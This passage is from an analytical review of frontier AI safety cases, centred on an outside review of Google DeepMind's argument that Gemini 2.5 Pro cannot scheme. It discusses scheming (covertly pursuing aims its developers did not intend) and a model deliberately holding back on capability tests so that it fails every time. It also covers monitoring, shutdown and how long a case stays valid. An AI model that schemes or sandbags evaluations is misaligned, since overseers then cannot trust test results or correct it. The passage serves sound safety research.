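One judgement is whether executives would switch off a profitable model within a day. A successful drill is only modest evidence of that, and I doubt anyone could distinguish 99.3% confidence from 97%. The numbers are more useful for comparing doubts. In the researchers' example, settling the doubt about detection would raise confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while settling the one about shutdown would raise it only to 0.20. A team could reasonably start with detection, although the size of each improvement is also a guess.

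To make such guesses repeatable, the researchers had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts such as economists and policy analysts. The copies revised their answers over up to five rounds after receiving a summary of the previous round, as human experts do in the Delphi method. They gave a 71% probability to the concern that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, and 67% to the concern that developers have reasons to avoid a shutdown.

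Ten repetitions of the procedure gave similar answers, which shows only that it is repeatable. All 50 "experts" learned from the same training data, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The method was better calibrated than the human forecasts on 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, but those questions had definite answers to check against. There is no such record yet for doubts about a safety case, and using a stronger model would not create one.

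The arithmetic also cannot reveal a gap in the reasoning. The example treats seven days as short enough because no previous attack of a new kind caused more than $1 billion in losses in the seven days after detection. This leaves out damage done before detection, which could be most of the total if an attack goes unnoticed for months.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In July 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue aims that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined the argument using Assurance 2.0 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They say the closest earlier work is a set of reviews by the evaluation group METR of Anthropic's risk reports. They had limited contact with Google DeepMind.

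DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Situational awareness means knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how its developers deploy it. If both are necessary, showing that the model lacks either one is enough to show that it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

The reviewers doubted that stealth and situational awareness are both necessary. For example, a prompt might give the model information that it could not have worked out for itself. They recommended requiring the case to show that both abilities are missing. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that each ability is missing and treats the two as independent. The assessor's overall confidence is 96% if one missing ability is enough, but 64% if both must be missing.

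DeepMind's requirement for such a high level of stealth assumes that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion, but the CrowdStrike accident, which required no concealment, is enough to refute the assumption as DeepMind worded it.

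The reviewers weighed the test results using the logic of confirmation measures, but rated them in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They judged the results to be moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacks them in the way that would matter in deployment.

The reviewers gave no point estimates because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the results would carry over to deployment. For example, nine of the 11 situational awareness tests required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. If a model with the ability would still fail any one test half the time, the probability of it failing 11 independent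 tests would be 1 in 2,048, but the probability of it failing three would be 1 in 8. A formula that treated all 11 tests as independent would therefore greatly overstate the evidence.

A model might also have the ability but not use it during a test. Repeating the test would not resolve this doubt, because a model that was holding back could fail every time.

The two reviewers who weighed the evidence valued having to look at it from several angles, but did not find the exercise's outputs directly useful. Their reasons are still more informative than a figure would have been, because a reader who thinks the configuration tests are more varied than the reviewers allow can see which judgement to dispute.

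The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as exploratory research. Some of their complaints, such as departures from the rules of the claims-argument-evidence notation, matter much less for research. DeepMind's paper also did not define severe harm or make clear whether "the model" included its tools and memory. These gaps matter for either purpose, because a developer must know what the case covers to tell whether a change affects it.

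**When the case expires.** DeepMind's safety process assumes that if one model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will too. The reviewers object that the case relies on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are deliberately improving because they also make products more useful. They want each case to state how long it should hold and what would end it sooner, including a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment. This is one of their most practical recommendations because developers can list these triggers before release without estimating any probabilities.

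### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that much of the work on frontier AI has adopted the safety case without the engineering that should go with it. Advocates of safety cases for frontier AI point to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The three reply that this justification fails if developers don't use those industries' techniques. Habli is also one of the three researchers who named the dynamic safety case in 2015.

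Feakins and his co-authors object mainly that the safety argument for a frontier model usually begins when the model is ready for release. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and bird-strike tests are only one step in showing this. A typical case for a frontier model instead argues that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and his co-authors would start the case before training and continue it until the developer retires the model. Early decisions could include changing the training to limit what the model can do with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

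Starting earlier would add evidence that does not depend on the model's behaviour in a test. But the comparison with engines is limited, because engine designers can usually predict what a stronger blade will do, while AI developers often have to test a model to find out what a change in training did. A record of careful decisions can therefore support the test results but can't replace them.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise a proposal to review a "risk case" alongside the safety case. They note that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. The DeepMind review gives some reason to keep the idea. It includes three "counter-cases", arguments that the safety case did not justify its conclusion. One was that tests of one model version do not cover the next unless the developer controls and retests changes. Feakins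 and colleagues want developers to address a similar problem.

### Keeping up with releases

Lee and colleagues doubt that developers can yet keep a dynamic case up to date at the scale of frontier AI. Live data can overwhelm the people who assess it, updating the argument automatically is computationally complex, and there are no common standards or robust tools for this work. Of the 112 studies they reviewed, at most a tenth linked claims to monitoring in operation and to decisions about the system.

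Judgement is the slowest step, and better tools would not remove it. The DeepMind review took six people about a day a week for three months, and it appeared nine months after the case. It was only the first round, with no reply from the developer to assess. A company that releases a model every few months could not wait for a full review each time.

Lee and colleagues suggest that language models could draft parts of the assurance case for people to check. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that such documents can look coherent even when nobody understands them. They propose that the person who approves a deployment should show an ability to explain the argument, reason from it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They have devised tests of these skills but have not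 yet given them to a decision-maker.

Reviewing less each time is more workable. If every test result is recorded with the model version, tools and instructions that produced it, a change reopens only the claims that depend on the results it affects. Defeaters also carry over well to frontier models, because a doubt such as "the model may have held back in the test" needs no failure rate and remains open for the next version until somebody answers it. Triggers need more care, because a benchmark score above its limit is a good reason to review the case again but doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe.

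The risk calculations for vehicles use counts of how often each barrier worked, and they cannot be applied in the same way to frontier AI models. A developer can measure the share of test requests that a safeguard blocks, but has no sound way to convert that share into a rate of severe harm across all the model's uses. An overall confidence figure has the same problem, because checking its calibration would require knowing how often models that developers had called safe went on to cause severe harm.

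### Counting again when the use is fixed

Some of the missing data become available once a customer gives the model a specific job. Lee and colleagues describe a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two human reviewers who score contract bids. Bids have no correct score, so they argued that the new arrangement was no worse than the old one. In a trial with 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% with two humans.

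The comparison is sensible, but the threshold does not match the claim. It allows any inconsistency up to 5%, so a rate of 4.9% would pass even though it is well above the human rate. Agreement also does not establish fairness, because an AI and a human can share a bias. Still, a reviewer can find and correct these faults, and the customer can keep counting disagreements after the system goes into use.

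Such a customer still depends on the developer for evidence about the model itself. Barrett and colleagues consider a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The company would benefit from a safety case for the model that it could include in its own, but Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers do not currently provide one. A developer's plan for shutting down the agent would also not be enough, because switching it off does not stop the code already running in robots the company has sold.
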